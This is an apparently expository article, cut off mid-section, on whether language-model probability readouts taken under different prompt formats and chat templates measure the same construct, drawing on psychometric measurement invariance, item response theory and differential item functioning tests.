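# Does a language model's probability readout measure the same construct across prompt formats?

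## How a probability readout is taken and what a prompt format changes

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots write by repeatedly using these probabilities to pick a continuation and adding it to the text. Researchers also use the probabilities as measurements. A linguist compares the probabilities of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence to find out whether a model has learned a rule of English. An evaluator takes the probability of the right answer to an exam question as a sign of the model's knowledge. A developer who has one model grade another's writing can turn the probabilities of the possible grades into a score. A probability readout is any number that is computed from the probabilities a model assigns to text and used as a measurement.

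Every readout depends on the exact text before it. The same exam question can be given to a model on its own, after a few worked examples, or as a message in a conversation, and the readouts will usually differ. The prompt format is everything about this presentation except the content of the question: the wording, answer labels, order of options, examples, and conversational wrapping. Researchers often compare readouts across formats, and in doing so they assume that the readouts reflect the same underlying quantity.

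### Tokens and log-probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces from a fixed vocabulary. For each token $w$ in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score $z_w$, and a function known as the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(w\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v}e^{z_v}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and the result is the next-token distribution. To take a measurement from a question, we choose a point in the text and a token whose probability we read there. The textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models* uses a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by the start of an answer, "Charles". The probability of "Darwin" as the next token is a readout.

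Longer strings need the chain rule. The probability of a whole string is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the probability of a model's completion as the product of its token probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the string has probability 0.01. These products become unmanageably small for longer sentences, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The log-probability of the same string is the sum of $-1.61$, $-0.69$ and $-2.30$, about $-4.6$. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and each further token either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

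### Base models, post-trained models and the chat template

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token of a huge body of text. They then usually train it further to follow instructions or to satisfy human preferences. The resulting post-trained model still produces a distribution over tokens, but the further training shapes that distribution differently. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, note that conventional instruction tuning computes its loss only on the response, not on the prompt. Training on rewards departs further from text prediction. Wagner and Abend (2025) explain in *Express Your Doubts* that a reward attaches to a single output, so a model would maximize it by placing all its probability on the best response. Developers add a penalty to keep the model from drifting that far.

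Post-training normally uses text formatted as a conversation. A chat template sets this format by wrapping each message in special tokens and role labels that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide to a widely used software library, stresses that a chat model is still continuing a sequence of tokens. Even models trained from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, can use different markers. According to the guide, using the wrong markers makes such models perform drastically worse.

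The documentation of a common benchmarking program, lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, has an example of one item in both forms. Laid side by side, the pieces are these:

| Part of the input | Plain text | Inside a chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Before the item | nothing | a marker that opens the user's turn |
| The item | Question: What color is the sky? Answer: | the same words |
| Between item and answer | a space | a marker that opens the assistant's turn, with no space |
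| The answer to score | blue | blue |

The question would look the same to a reader, but the chat format puts it inside a user's message, starts the answer in a new message, and removes the space before the answer. The missing space matters because many tokenizers encode "blue" with and without a leading space as two different tokens. Templates can also add text. The one for Alibaba's Qwen3 models can open the reply with an empty pair of reasoning markers, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* illustrates. When an evaluator includes worked examples, lm-evaluation-harness by default turns them into earlier messages in the conversation.

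### The main readouts

*In Case You Missed It* (2024) gives two practical reasons for scoring a model's probabilities instead of marking an answer it writes. The method yields meaningful results with base models, which may not answer in an orderly way, and it removes the need to extract an answer from free text.

The oldest readout involves no question at all. Sentence likelihood is the summed log-probability of a sentence's tokens:

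$$L(s)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

For a multiple-choice item with $k$ options, let $\ell_i$ be the log-probability of option $i$ after the prompt $x$. The option probability rescales the options so that they sum to one:

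$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{\ell_j}}$$

The prompt format determines what text is scored as "option $i$". *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. The evaluator can score the full text of each answer without listing the answers in the prompt, list them with letters and score only the letters, or list them without letters and score the full text. Every extra token lowers a full text's log-probability, so evaluators often correct for length before rescaling. A full text may also lose probability to other wordings of the same answer. Evaluators can also use the unscaled probability of the correct option, which ignores the other options.

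A third family asks a question about an item and reads the probability of the reply. Hu and Levy's prompts include one that asks whether a sentence is a good sentence of English and requests Yes or No. Rescaled, the readout is

$$q=\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid x)}{P(\text{Yes}\mid x)+P(\text{No}\mid x)}$$

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used a probability readout to assess a model's own answers. Their prompt repeats a question, adds a proposed answer, and offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". What they call P(True) is strictly the probability of the label "(A)", not the word "True". They were interested in its calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

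Last comes the score of an LLM judge, a language model that grades texts. If the permitted grades are $s_1,\dots,s_m$, the probability-weighted score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i} s_i\,P(s_i\mid x)}{\sum_{i} P(s_i\mid x)}$$

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced this weighting because judges tended to give most texts the same whole number. With it, one summary in the paper gets 2.59 for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which a judge with 60% probability on "30" and 40% on "40" gives 34. Both papers' printed formulas leave out the division by the grades' total probability, which makes no difference when that total is 100%. If the total is only 50%, with 30% on "30" and 20% on "40", the undivided sum falls to 17, even though the ratio between the two grades' probabilities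 is the same.

Commercial interfaces often hide part of the distribution, so researchers have to decide how to fill in what is missing. GPT-4 returned no token probabilities when Liu and colleagues ran their study, so they sampled 20 grades per text and used the frequencies, which come in steps of 0.05. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps those that are valid answer letters and rescales their probabilities. Options missing from the 20 get an approximate share of the leftover probability. If no valid letter has a usable probability, every option gets the same value, which makes missing data look like the opinion of an undecided respondent.

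### Two formats are two conditions

All these formulas contain $x$, and $x includes the format, so an answer $a$ has one probability after the plain prompt, $P(a\mid x_{\text{plain}})$, and another after the chat prompt, $P(a\mid x_{\text{chat}})$. Each distribution must sum to one over the whole vocabulary, but the axioms of probability don't constrain how the two relate, because they are conditional on different strings. A model can give "blue" a probability of 0.9 after one prompt and 0.2 after the other without violating those axioms.

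Researchers disagree about whether a direct readout and a question prompt should give the same probabilities. Hu and Levy consider the words "The keys to the cabinet", given once as the start of a sentence and once inside a question about which word is most likely to follow. They argue that a model that performed the second task perfectly would have the same distribution over the next word in both cases, though nothing guarantees that a real model will. Wagner and Abend reject this ideal. If "are" follows in 70% of similar texts, a good continuation model gives it a probability of about 0.7. But "are" is always the best answer to the question, so a good answering model gives it a probability close to 1. The two sides differ on what the probability in the question format should represent, which can't be settled by a formula.

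Two prompt formats can give different numbers that carry the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do, or give equal numbers by accident. Determining whether their readouts reflect one quantity therefore requires evidence about how the numbers behave over many items.

### What rescaling hides

Rescaling can make two very different distributions look identical. Suppose a prompt asks a Yes-or-No question, in three formats:

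| P(Yes) | P(No) | Probability on both options | Rescaled P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The rescaled value depends only on the ratio of Yes to No, which is 3 in the first two rows and 10 in the third. From the first row to the second, the probability of "Yes" falls a hundredfold, but the rescaled value does not change. In the second format, the probability that the model writes something other than Yes or No next is 99.6%. Reports of the rescaled value should therefore include the total probability on the two options, so that readers can recover the original probabilities.

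Real prompts produce cases far more extreme than the second row. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models forecast how many of a hundred readers would correctly answer a question about a passage if they saw only a short note about it. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but the prompt also quoted the question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. On one item, Qwen3-4B put practically all its probability on "A" as the first token of the reply. The five numbers together received about $5\times10^{-12}$, which can still be rescaled to give a forecast.

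Guo and colleagues call the total probability on the options' distinct first tokens the option mass, and treat a median below 0.5 as a failure. All nine post-trained models they tested on this prompt, each in its own chat template, failed, with medians from about $3\times10^{-15}$ to 0.39. The causes differed between models. The Qwen3 models mostly began by answering the quoted question. Falcon's template leaves out a final space, and on every item the model's most probable next token was a space or a line break at the position where the researchers read a number. The experiment has no plain-text condition, so it cannot show how much of the problem a template causes in general.

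Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised all nine median masses above 0.5. For three Qwen3 models, the researchers also checked whether the forecasts ranked correct readers above incorrect ones. With this opening, the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The gain was modest, and by squared error the forecasts made with this opening were still slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

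A score can be useful even when the mass is low. In a second test, Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" for the same three models' own answers to trivia questions. The two words held a median of at most $5\times10^{-8}$ of the probability, but their rescaled ratio still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86. High mass does not guarantee a good score either. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that listing the choices in the prompt substantially raises the mass on them but does not always improve accuracy. Low mass is a warning that the model is probably predicting something else at that position, but researchers need a separate check to find out whether the score still tracks its target.

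### Weights and format

Comparisons between base and post-trained models usually change both the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the prompt format. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), for instance, base models received a statement to complete, while instruction-tuned models received a direct question, inside a chat template if they had one. It is reasonable to test each model in a familiar format, but a difference in scores could then come from the training, the wording or the template.

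Separating the effect of post-training from the effect of the template requires holding one fixed while changing the other. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, did this for eight pairs of models, using prompts that invite a model to describe itself. Claims of inner experience, such as "I feel", appeared in 5.5% of replies from base models in plain text, 15% from post-trained models in plain text and 1% from post-trained models in their templates. Comparing only the first and last conditions would show a small decline and miss the larger rise and fall between them. Maczan measured written replies, graded by another model, rather than probabilities, so the result supports the study design more than any claim about readouts.

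The design does not test base models inside a template. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) includes that combination for the Qwen2.5 family, in a check on how well models agree with a reference ordering. The instruction-tuned model scored higher than its base model at every size, both in plain text and in the template. However, the average margin grew a great deal in the template for two of the instruction-tuned models, so a claim about how much higher they scored would not have held across formats.

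Changing a model's weights can also shift one probability readout and leave another almost unchanged. Chatterjee and colleagues compared models before and after conventional instruction tuning, using prompts and responses from a training set. The average log-probability of the prompts fell, but the average for responses given their prompts hardly changed, except in Mistral-7B. Tuning would therefore seem to have changed these models much more to someone who scored the questions alone than to someone who scored the answers.

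So the question has to be asked separately for each readout. If the same items are given to a base model in plain text, to the post-trained model in plain text, and to the post-trained model in its chat template, do the three sets of numbers measure the same thing? If they only partly do, which comparisons between them still hold?

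## Measurement invariance and what "the same construct" requires

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. When respondents in two countries fill in the same questionnaire, their average scores may differ because the people differ or because the questions work differently in each country. Specialists in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, have developed tests to separate these explanations, and most of their ideas also apply to prompt formats.

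A construct is an attribute, such as knowledge of biology or extraversion, that researchers cannot observe directly but suppose underlies a range of behavior. An indicator is an observable quantity that should vary with the construct, such as an answer to an exam question, a rating on a questionnaire, or a probability readout. Statistical models represent the construct as a latent variable, whose values researchers infer from the indicators.

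In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), Wang, Jiang and colleagues urged AI evaluators to adopt this approach. Benchmarks scored models on fixed lists of tasks, so the scores gave little basis for predicting performance on other tasks. They wanted evaluators to identify the constructs that explain performance across many tasks, write items for them, and check that the resulting scores were consistent and predicted relevant outcomes. They cited an earlier analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks, in which three constructs (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) explained a high proportion of the variation. They also warned against simply borrowing human tests. For example, fast processing tends to go with intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

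### The formal condition

The definition of invariance comes from research on biased test items. In 1980 the psychometrician Frederic Lord proposed that an unbiased item has the same curve in every group, where the curve relates ability to the chance of a right answer. Gideon Mellenbergh introduced a more general definition in 1989, which Meredith (1993) developed in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. With prompt format in the place of group membership, it is

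$$P(Y\mid\theta,\text{format})=P(Y\mid\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the readout and $\theta$ is the standing on the construct. The condition requires that, for any given $\theta$, $Y$ has the same distribution in every format. Two formats with equal averages but different amounts of noise therefore violate it.

Invariance does not require equal average scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, distinguish bias from impact, which is a score difference that comes from a real difference in the trait. A post-trained model might outscore its base model because it knows more, which would be impact, or because the chat format raises the readout at every level of knowledge, which would be bias. We can't tell which happened from the two averages alone.

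Some researchers would not apply this condition to prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires invariance when someone interprets a difference in average scores between groups, such as humans and models, as a difference in the construct. It treats comparisons across prompt variants as a matter of reliability, meaning the consistency of repeated measurements. That is reasonable for small rewordings that an evaluator intends to average over. But someone who reports that a model knows more in its chat template than in plain text is interpreting a difference between formats as a difference in the construct, so by the paper's criterion they need evidence of invariance.

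### Measuring sentences or measuring models

To use the definition, we have to say what $\theta$ is a property of. Studies of language models define this in two ways, which require different data.

| | Within-model design | Between-model design |
|---|---|---|
| Objects measured | sentences or answers | models |
| Indicators | the formats | the test items |
| Role of the format | one of several readings of the same object | the group in which a model takes the test |
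| Data needed | many sentences or answers | many models |
| Typical claim | this model favors sentence A over sentence B | model A knows more than model B |

Suppose a researcher scores a thousand sentences with one model, once in plain text and once in a chat template. In this within-model design, the formats are like two instruments that measure the same sentences. If the researcher instead gives an exam to fifty models in both formats, the models are like human examinees, and the formats are like different countries where the exam is given.

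Good results in one design do not guarantee good results in the other. For example, two models' right answers might have average log-odds of 1.0 and 0.6 in plain text, where the log-odds of an answer with probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A chat template adds 0.2 to every answer of the stronger model and 1.0 to every answer of the weaker one. Within each model, the formats correlate perfectly across questions because every answer has moved by the same amount. But the averages are now 1.2 and 1.6, so the ranking of the models has reversed. Conversely, a template that makes some questions easier and others harder, equally for all models, can change the order of the questions without changing the ranking of the models.

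### Four levels of invariance

Factor analysis turns the definition into something that researchers can test in stages. It describes a continuous indicator by the equation

$$Y=\nu+\lambda\eta+\varepsilon$$

Factor analysts write $\eta$ for the standing on the construct. The intercept $\nu$ is the expected readout when $\eta$ is zero, and the loading $\lambda$ is how much the expected readout rises when $\eta$ rises by one. The residual $\varepsilon$ contains everything else, including random noise and whatever is peculiar to that indicator. In a between-model design, each test item has its own intercept, loading and residual variance, and the question is whether these stay the same across formats.

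| Level | What is equal across formats | What it allows us to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items depend on which constructs | no numbers, only the pattern |
| Metric | the loadings as well | differences between models, and the construct's relations with other variables |
| Scalar | the intercepts as well | average levels of the construct |
| Strict | the residual variances as well | individual scores, including their spread and precision |

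If configural invariance fails, either the items reflect different constructs in the two formats or different items reflect the same construct in each. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, concludes that researchers cannot compare scores on the scale in either case.

Metric invariance gives the construct the same unit in both formats. Within a format, the difference between two models' expected readouts is $\lambda(\eta_1-\eta_2)$ because the intercept cancels, and this difference is the same in both formats if $\lambda$ is. A researcher could then compare how fast knowledge rises with model size in plain text and in chat. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of the European Social Survey, notes that covariances and unstandardized regression coefficients become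 comparable under metric invariance. Averages are still not comparable, because a format may add a constant to an item. Scalar invariance rules that out, so any difference in expected scores must come from the construct.

Researchers disagree about whether scalar invariance is enough. Meredith argued that fairness in hiring or admissions needs strict invariance, because if scores are noisier in one group, equally qualified applicants from different groups have different chances of passing the cutoff. Wu, Li and Zumbo, in the journal *Practical Assessment, Research & Evaluation*, call strict invariance necessary for comparing constructs at all. Other researchers think that even the lower levels are too strict. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, points out that Christian Welzel, who created the index of values it uses, rejects strict requirements of invariance,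 and that the index lacks invariance across countries even among humans. A sensible response is to match the level of invariance to the claim. Someone who only needs to know which of two models is better can tolerate violations that would invalidate a comparison of averages.

The tests add one set of constraints at a time and check how much worse the equation fits. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applied them to questionnaire answers that language models simulated for men and women. The comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is best, was 0.954 with only the configural pattern in common, 0.953 with equal loadings, and 0.932 with equal intercepts. Each step added 19 constraints, but the first raised the chi-square statistic, a measure of misfit, by 37 and the second by 273. Many researchers treat a fall in the CFI of more than 0.01 as a warning. On these results, the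 construct's relations with other variables can be compared between the simulated men and women, but comparisons of their averages are doubtful.

### An example on the log-odds scale

The same equation describes a within-model design if each format has one intercept and one loading for all items. Suppose that a model answers Yes or No to a question about each of many sentences, and the readout is the log-odds of Yes. In plain text $\nu=0$ and $\lambda=1$. In the chat template $\nu=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$. Leaving out the residual, two sentences read as follows:

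| Sentence | $\eta$ | Log-odds, plain | Log-odds, chat | P(Yes), plain | P(Yes), chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Both formats rank B above A, but the log-odds gap between the sentences is 0.8 in plain text and 1.6 in chat. The gaps in probability are 0.18 and 0.21, which look almost alike because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens as it approaches one. A researcher who worked only with probabilities could easily miss that the loading had doubled.

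Comparing a number from one format with a number from the other is worse. Sentence B in plain text scores 0.73 and sentence A in chat scores 0.71, which are nearly equal, although the sentences differ by 0.8 on the construct. A fixed cutoff of 0.7 would accept only B in plain text but both sentences in chat. We couldn't fix the comparison by assuming that chat scores run high, because the two lines cross at $\eta=-0.5$, where both formats give 0.38, and below that point the chat score is lower. At $\eta=-1$, the plain format gives 0.27 and the chat format 0.18.

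If we knew the intercepts and loadings, we could convert one scale to the other, which is the idea behind recalibration. A cruder method is to standardize the log-odds within each format, so that each score measures how far a sentence is above or below that format's average. In this example, the standardized scores agree exactly. But standardizing also removes any real change in the average, so we can't use it to tell whether a model favors the sentences more in chat than in plain text.

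Borsboom and colleagues discuss the same trade-off with an imaginary questionnaire about height. One item is "I would do well on a basketball team". People tend to compare themselves with others of their own sex, so a woman is more likely to agree than a man of the same height. The item is biased as a measure of absolute height, but it may be a good measure of height relative to one's own sex. Discarding it would lose information. Similarly, a readout can be useful for ranking sentences within one format even though its values mean something different in another.

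Real readouts have residuals, which make even the order of the sentences uncertain. If the residuals in the example are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, A scores above B in 29% of pairs of readings in plain text and 13% in chat. The chat format is more precise here because its larger loading spreads the sentences further apart relative to the noise.

Two formats are also too few to test whether the readouts reflect one construct. They give us three statistics (two variances and a covariance), but the equation has four unknowns (two loadings and two residual variances), even with the construct's variance fixed at one. With a third format we can estimate the unknowns, but we need a fourth to test whether the equation fits. A high correlation between plain and chat scores is therefore encouraging, but it is compatible with many different loadings.

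### Right and wrong answers

Many benchmarks record only whether an answer is right, and a straight line is a poor description of a score that can only be 0 or 1. Item response theory replaces it with a curve. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, compared the two approaches on mood ratings from Minnesota and China, and both begin by putting the groups on a common scale. The two-parameter logistic model, due to Allan Birnbaum, gives the probability that respondent $i$ answers item $j$ correctly as

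$$P(Y_{ij}=1\mid\theta_i)=\frac{e^{a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}{1+e^{a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is one half. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Invariance requires each item to have the same $a_j$ and $b_j$ in every format. A rise in difficulty lowers the log-odds of a right answer by the same amount for every model, whereas a rise in discrimination raises them for models with ability above $b_j$ and lowers them for models below it.

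The curve's log-odds are $a_j\theta_i-a_jb_j$, which has the same form as the factor equation, with the discrimination $a_j$ as the loading and $-a_jb_j$ as the intercept. A test item with the numbers from the example would have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 in plain text, and a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of $-0.25$ in chat.

Noise matters more for right-or-wrong scores than for continuous ones. Meredith considered items that a respondent gets right whenever an underlying continuous response passes a threshold. He argued that, with normally distributed residuals, such items keep the same response curves in every group only if the underlying response is strictly invariant. Suppose the threshold is zero, the loading is 1 and the residual standard deviation is 1. A model at $\eta=1$ is then right 84% of the time, and a model at $\eta=-1$ 16% of the time. If a new format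 doubles the residual standard deviation and changes nothing else, the figures become 69% and 31%. The stronger model seems to know less and the weaker one more, although $\eta$ hasn't changed for either. So scalar invariance of the log-odds would not be enough to justify comparing accuracy across formats.

### Language models as respondents

All these tests assume a sample of respondents, and a between-model design can only sample from the models that developers have released. Many of these models are related, because one developer trains several sizes on similar data or several laboratories tune the same base model. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, used an unusually large sample of 244 models, but these came from 49 families, or about five models per family. If scores within a family correlated at 0.8, 244 models would estimate an average about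 as precisely as 58 unrelated ones. It is also unclear what population such a sample represents. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) left factor analysis out of *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* because nobody knows how to construct an appropriate sample of models.

Unlike a person, a language model that starts from a fresh context doesn't remember its first attempt at a test, so the same model can take every item in both formats. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses this to match scores under two prompts by model, language, repetition and questionnaire scale, and then tests whether the paired differences average zero. Pairing removes differences between models from the comparison, which makes small effects of the prompt easier to detect.

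But a paired difference shows only that the score changed. If we allow the standing on the construct to differ between formats, and take all loadings as 1, the expected difference is

$$E[Y_{\text{chat}}-Y_{\text{plain}}]=(\nu_{\text{chat}}-\nu_{\text{plain}})+(\eta_{\text{chat}}-\eta_{\text{plain}})$$

A rise of 0.5 on every item could come entirely from the intercepts or entirely from the construct, and the data would look the same. Researchers can usually assume that changing the answer sheet doesn't change a human respondent's ability. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) explains why this is harder to assume for a language model. It examines questionnaires in which the prompt also assigns the model a persona, so the same text is part of both the measuring instrument and the respondent. A chat template may work in a similar way. It may only change how the model expresses an answer, or it may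 lead the model to use knowledge that it doesn't use when continuing plain text.

If some items are known to work alike in both formats, researchers can use them as anchors to put the remaining items on a common scale. Otherwise, they have to decide what the construct is. If it is what the model can do under the best prompt, a format that lowers the score is a faulty instrument. If it is what the model does for users of a chat product, the chat score is the relevant one, and a plain-text score estimates something else.

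### Personality tests and configural failure

The clearest failures of invariance come from giving human personality tests to models. These studies compare models with people, which is a bigger change than switching from plain text to a chat template, but they show how a familiar test can lose its structure. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire that psychologists designed to measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For Llama 2, they read the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescaled them. For the GPT models, they recorded a single output token.

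The models' answers varied too little for factor analysis, so the researchers created variation. In two settings they added 100 short descriptions of fictional people to the prompts, and in another they fixed the answer to the first item and let the model continue. In human data the items fall into five blocks, one for each trait, and items worded in opposite directions load with opposite signs. None of the three models produced this pattern in any setting.

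A confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a pattern specified in advance, gave the same result. With the fictional people in the prompt, the five-factor model had a CFI between 0.24 and 0.58, below the usual standard of 0.95. Human answers to a similar questionnaire reached only 0.71, so some of the misfit comes from the five-trait theory rather than the language models. The difference between humans and language models was clearer when the researchers analyzed each trait separately and divided it into three subscales. Human answers then had an average CFI of 0.90, while the models' ranged from 0.39 to 0.61. Sühr and colleagues could not test for equal loadings or intercepts because there was no common pattern in which to compare them.

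Cronbach's alpha, a routine check of how closely a scale's items are related, would not have revealed this. It was between 0.70 and 0.94 for the models, and researchers usually accept values above 0.70. The structure also depended on the format. Llama 2 had higher loadings when earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt than when each item was presented alone. When the researchers fixed its first answer, its responses formed two components, though that setting also left out the fictional people.

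Those fictional people are the weakest part of the evidence. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which is more favorable to such tests, avoided conventional factor analysis on the ground that variation created by prompts is not random enough to stand in for differences between individuals. The failure to find five factors might therefore reflect the descriptions rather than the models. This objection largely does not apply to Zierahn and colleagues, whose respondents were 244 actual models. They did not find the five factors either. Four of the five traits merged, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

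They also found that instruction-tuned models scored closer to the socially desirable end than their base models did. Without the five-factor structure, this shows only that tuning changed the answers to certain questions, not that it made models more agreeable or less neurotic. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) leaves two explanations open when invariance between people and models fails: the test is flawed, or personality works differently in models, if they have one at all.

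### Invariance without validity

A measurement is valid if it reflects the construct researchers intend it to measure. Invariance doesn't guarantee validity, because two formats may both measure the same unintended thing. For example, a model that answers "4" to every item of a personality questionnaire, in both plain text and chat, gets identical scores in the two formats, but those scores don't measure its personality.

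Such models exist. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 instruction-tuned models a personality questionnaire of 300 items for *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, and five of them gave the same number every time. To find out what drove the others, the researchers used pairs of opposites such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", both of which measure neuroticism. A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A respondent who merely prefers high numbers agrees with both. If $\theta$ is the trait, $b$ the preference for one end of the scale and $m$ the scale's midpoint, a respondent's expected averages on the two kinds of item are

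$$\bar R_{\text{forward}}=\theta+b,\qquad \bar R_{\text{reverse}}=2m-\theta+b$$

When $\theta$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, the covariance of these averages across respondents is $\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2$. It is negative if respondents differ more in the trait $\theta$ than in the preference $b$, and positive if the reverse is true. The correlations for the five traits ranged from $-0.69$ to $-0.82$ among 20,993 people and from $+0.61$ to $+0.81$ among the models. Meyer and colleagues estimate that the preference accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

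Suppose a researcher gave these models the same questionnaire in a second format and found equal loadings and intercepts. The two formats would measure the same thing, but it would be mostly a tendency to choose one end of the scale. Adding formats with the same answer scale would not expose the problem. Reversing the wording of half the items would, because the trait would then push answers to the two halves toward opposite ends of the scale, while the tendency would push them all toward the same end.

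Researchers can also compare the scores with behavior. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism and racism, then had them write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users. The scores did not predict which models would show bias in these tasks, and some correlations were negative. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for psychologists, draws on a causal account of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the system has that attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. Good statistics on the scores do not establish either condition.

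This problem is easier to handle for knowledge than for personality, because researchers can check each format separately against a standard outside the model. They can score exam answers against a key and compare sentence likelihoods with people's judgments of grammaticality. But two formats can both pass such a check without being interchangeable. In the log-odds example, both formats rank the sentences correctly, apart from noise, and might predict human judgments well, but a readout of 0.73 in one and 0.71 in the other would still describe very different sentences.

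## Differential item functioning: finding the items that a format changes

Suppose a group of models scores lower on an exam in a chat template than in plain text. The template may have made every question slightly harder, or it may have left most questions alone and spoiled a few. An evaluator could correct for the first problem by subtracting a constant shift, and for the second by replacing the bad questions. Average scores don't show which problem occurred, so we have to look at the questions one at a time.

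When invariance fails for a single item, psychometricians call it differential item functioning (DIF). According to *A DIF Primer* (ETS, 2003), DIF occurs when people in different groups have about the same knowledge and skill but perform differently on a question. If we compare formats instead of groups, an item has DIF when equally able models have different chances of answering it correctly in plain text and in chat.

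Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, separate DIF from impact, the real difference in ability between groups, and stress the need to "compare the comparable". Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a large impact but no detectable DIF in HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behavior. Closed models averaged 0.78 and open-weight models 0.51, but among models with a similar overall tendency to refuse, no item showed a reliable difference between the two groups.

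With uniform DIF, the format changes only an item's difficulty, so it shifts weak and strong models alike. With non-uniform DIF, the format changes the item's discrimination, so it can even help weak models and hurt strong ones on the same question.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The best-known test for DIF compares models only with others of similar ability. Statisticians devised the Mantel–Haenszel procedure to combine several two-by-two tables, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discussed how to use it on exam items. The evaluator scores each model on the whole exam, sorts the models into strata by score, and counts the right and wrong answers to one question in each stratum. Here is an invented example with 100 models in each format and stratum:

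| Stratum | Format | Right | Wrong | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | plain | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Low scores | chat | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| High scores | plain | 80 | 20 | 4.00 |
| High scores | chat | 60 | 40 | 1.50 |

The odds of a right answer are 2.67 times as high in plain text as in chat in both strata. To combine the strata, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of right and wrong answers in plain text in stratum $k$, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers in chat, and $N_k$ the stratum's total. The common odds ratio is

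$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/N_k}=\frac{16+16}{6+6}=2.67$$

If the format made no difference, we would expect half of each stratum's right answers to come from plain text, which is 30 in the low stratum and 70 in the high one. The actual numbers are 40 and 80. The total excess of 20 is more than four times its standard deviation of 4.6. With the usual continuity correction, the chi-square statistic is 18.0 with one degree of freedom. Chance would produce a value that large about twice in 100,000 tests.

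ETS converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta, on which a negative number means that the item is harder in the second group:

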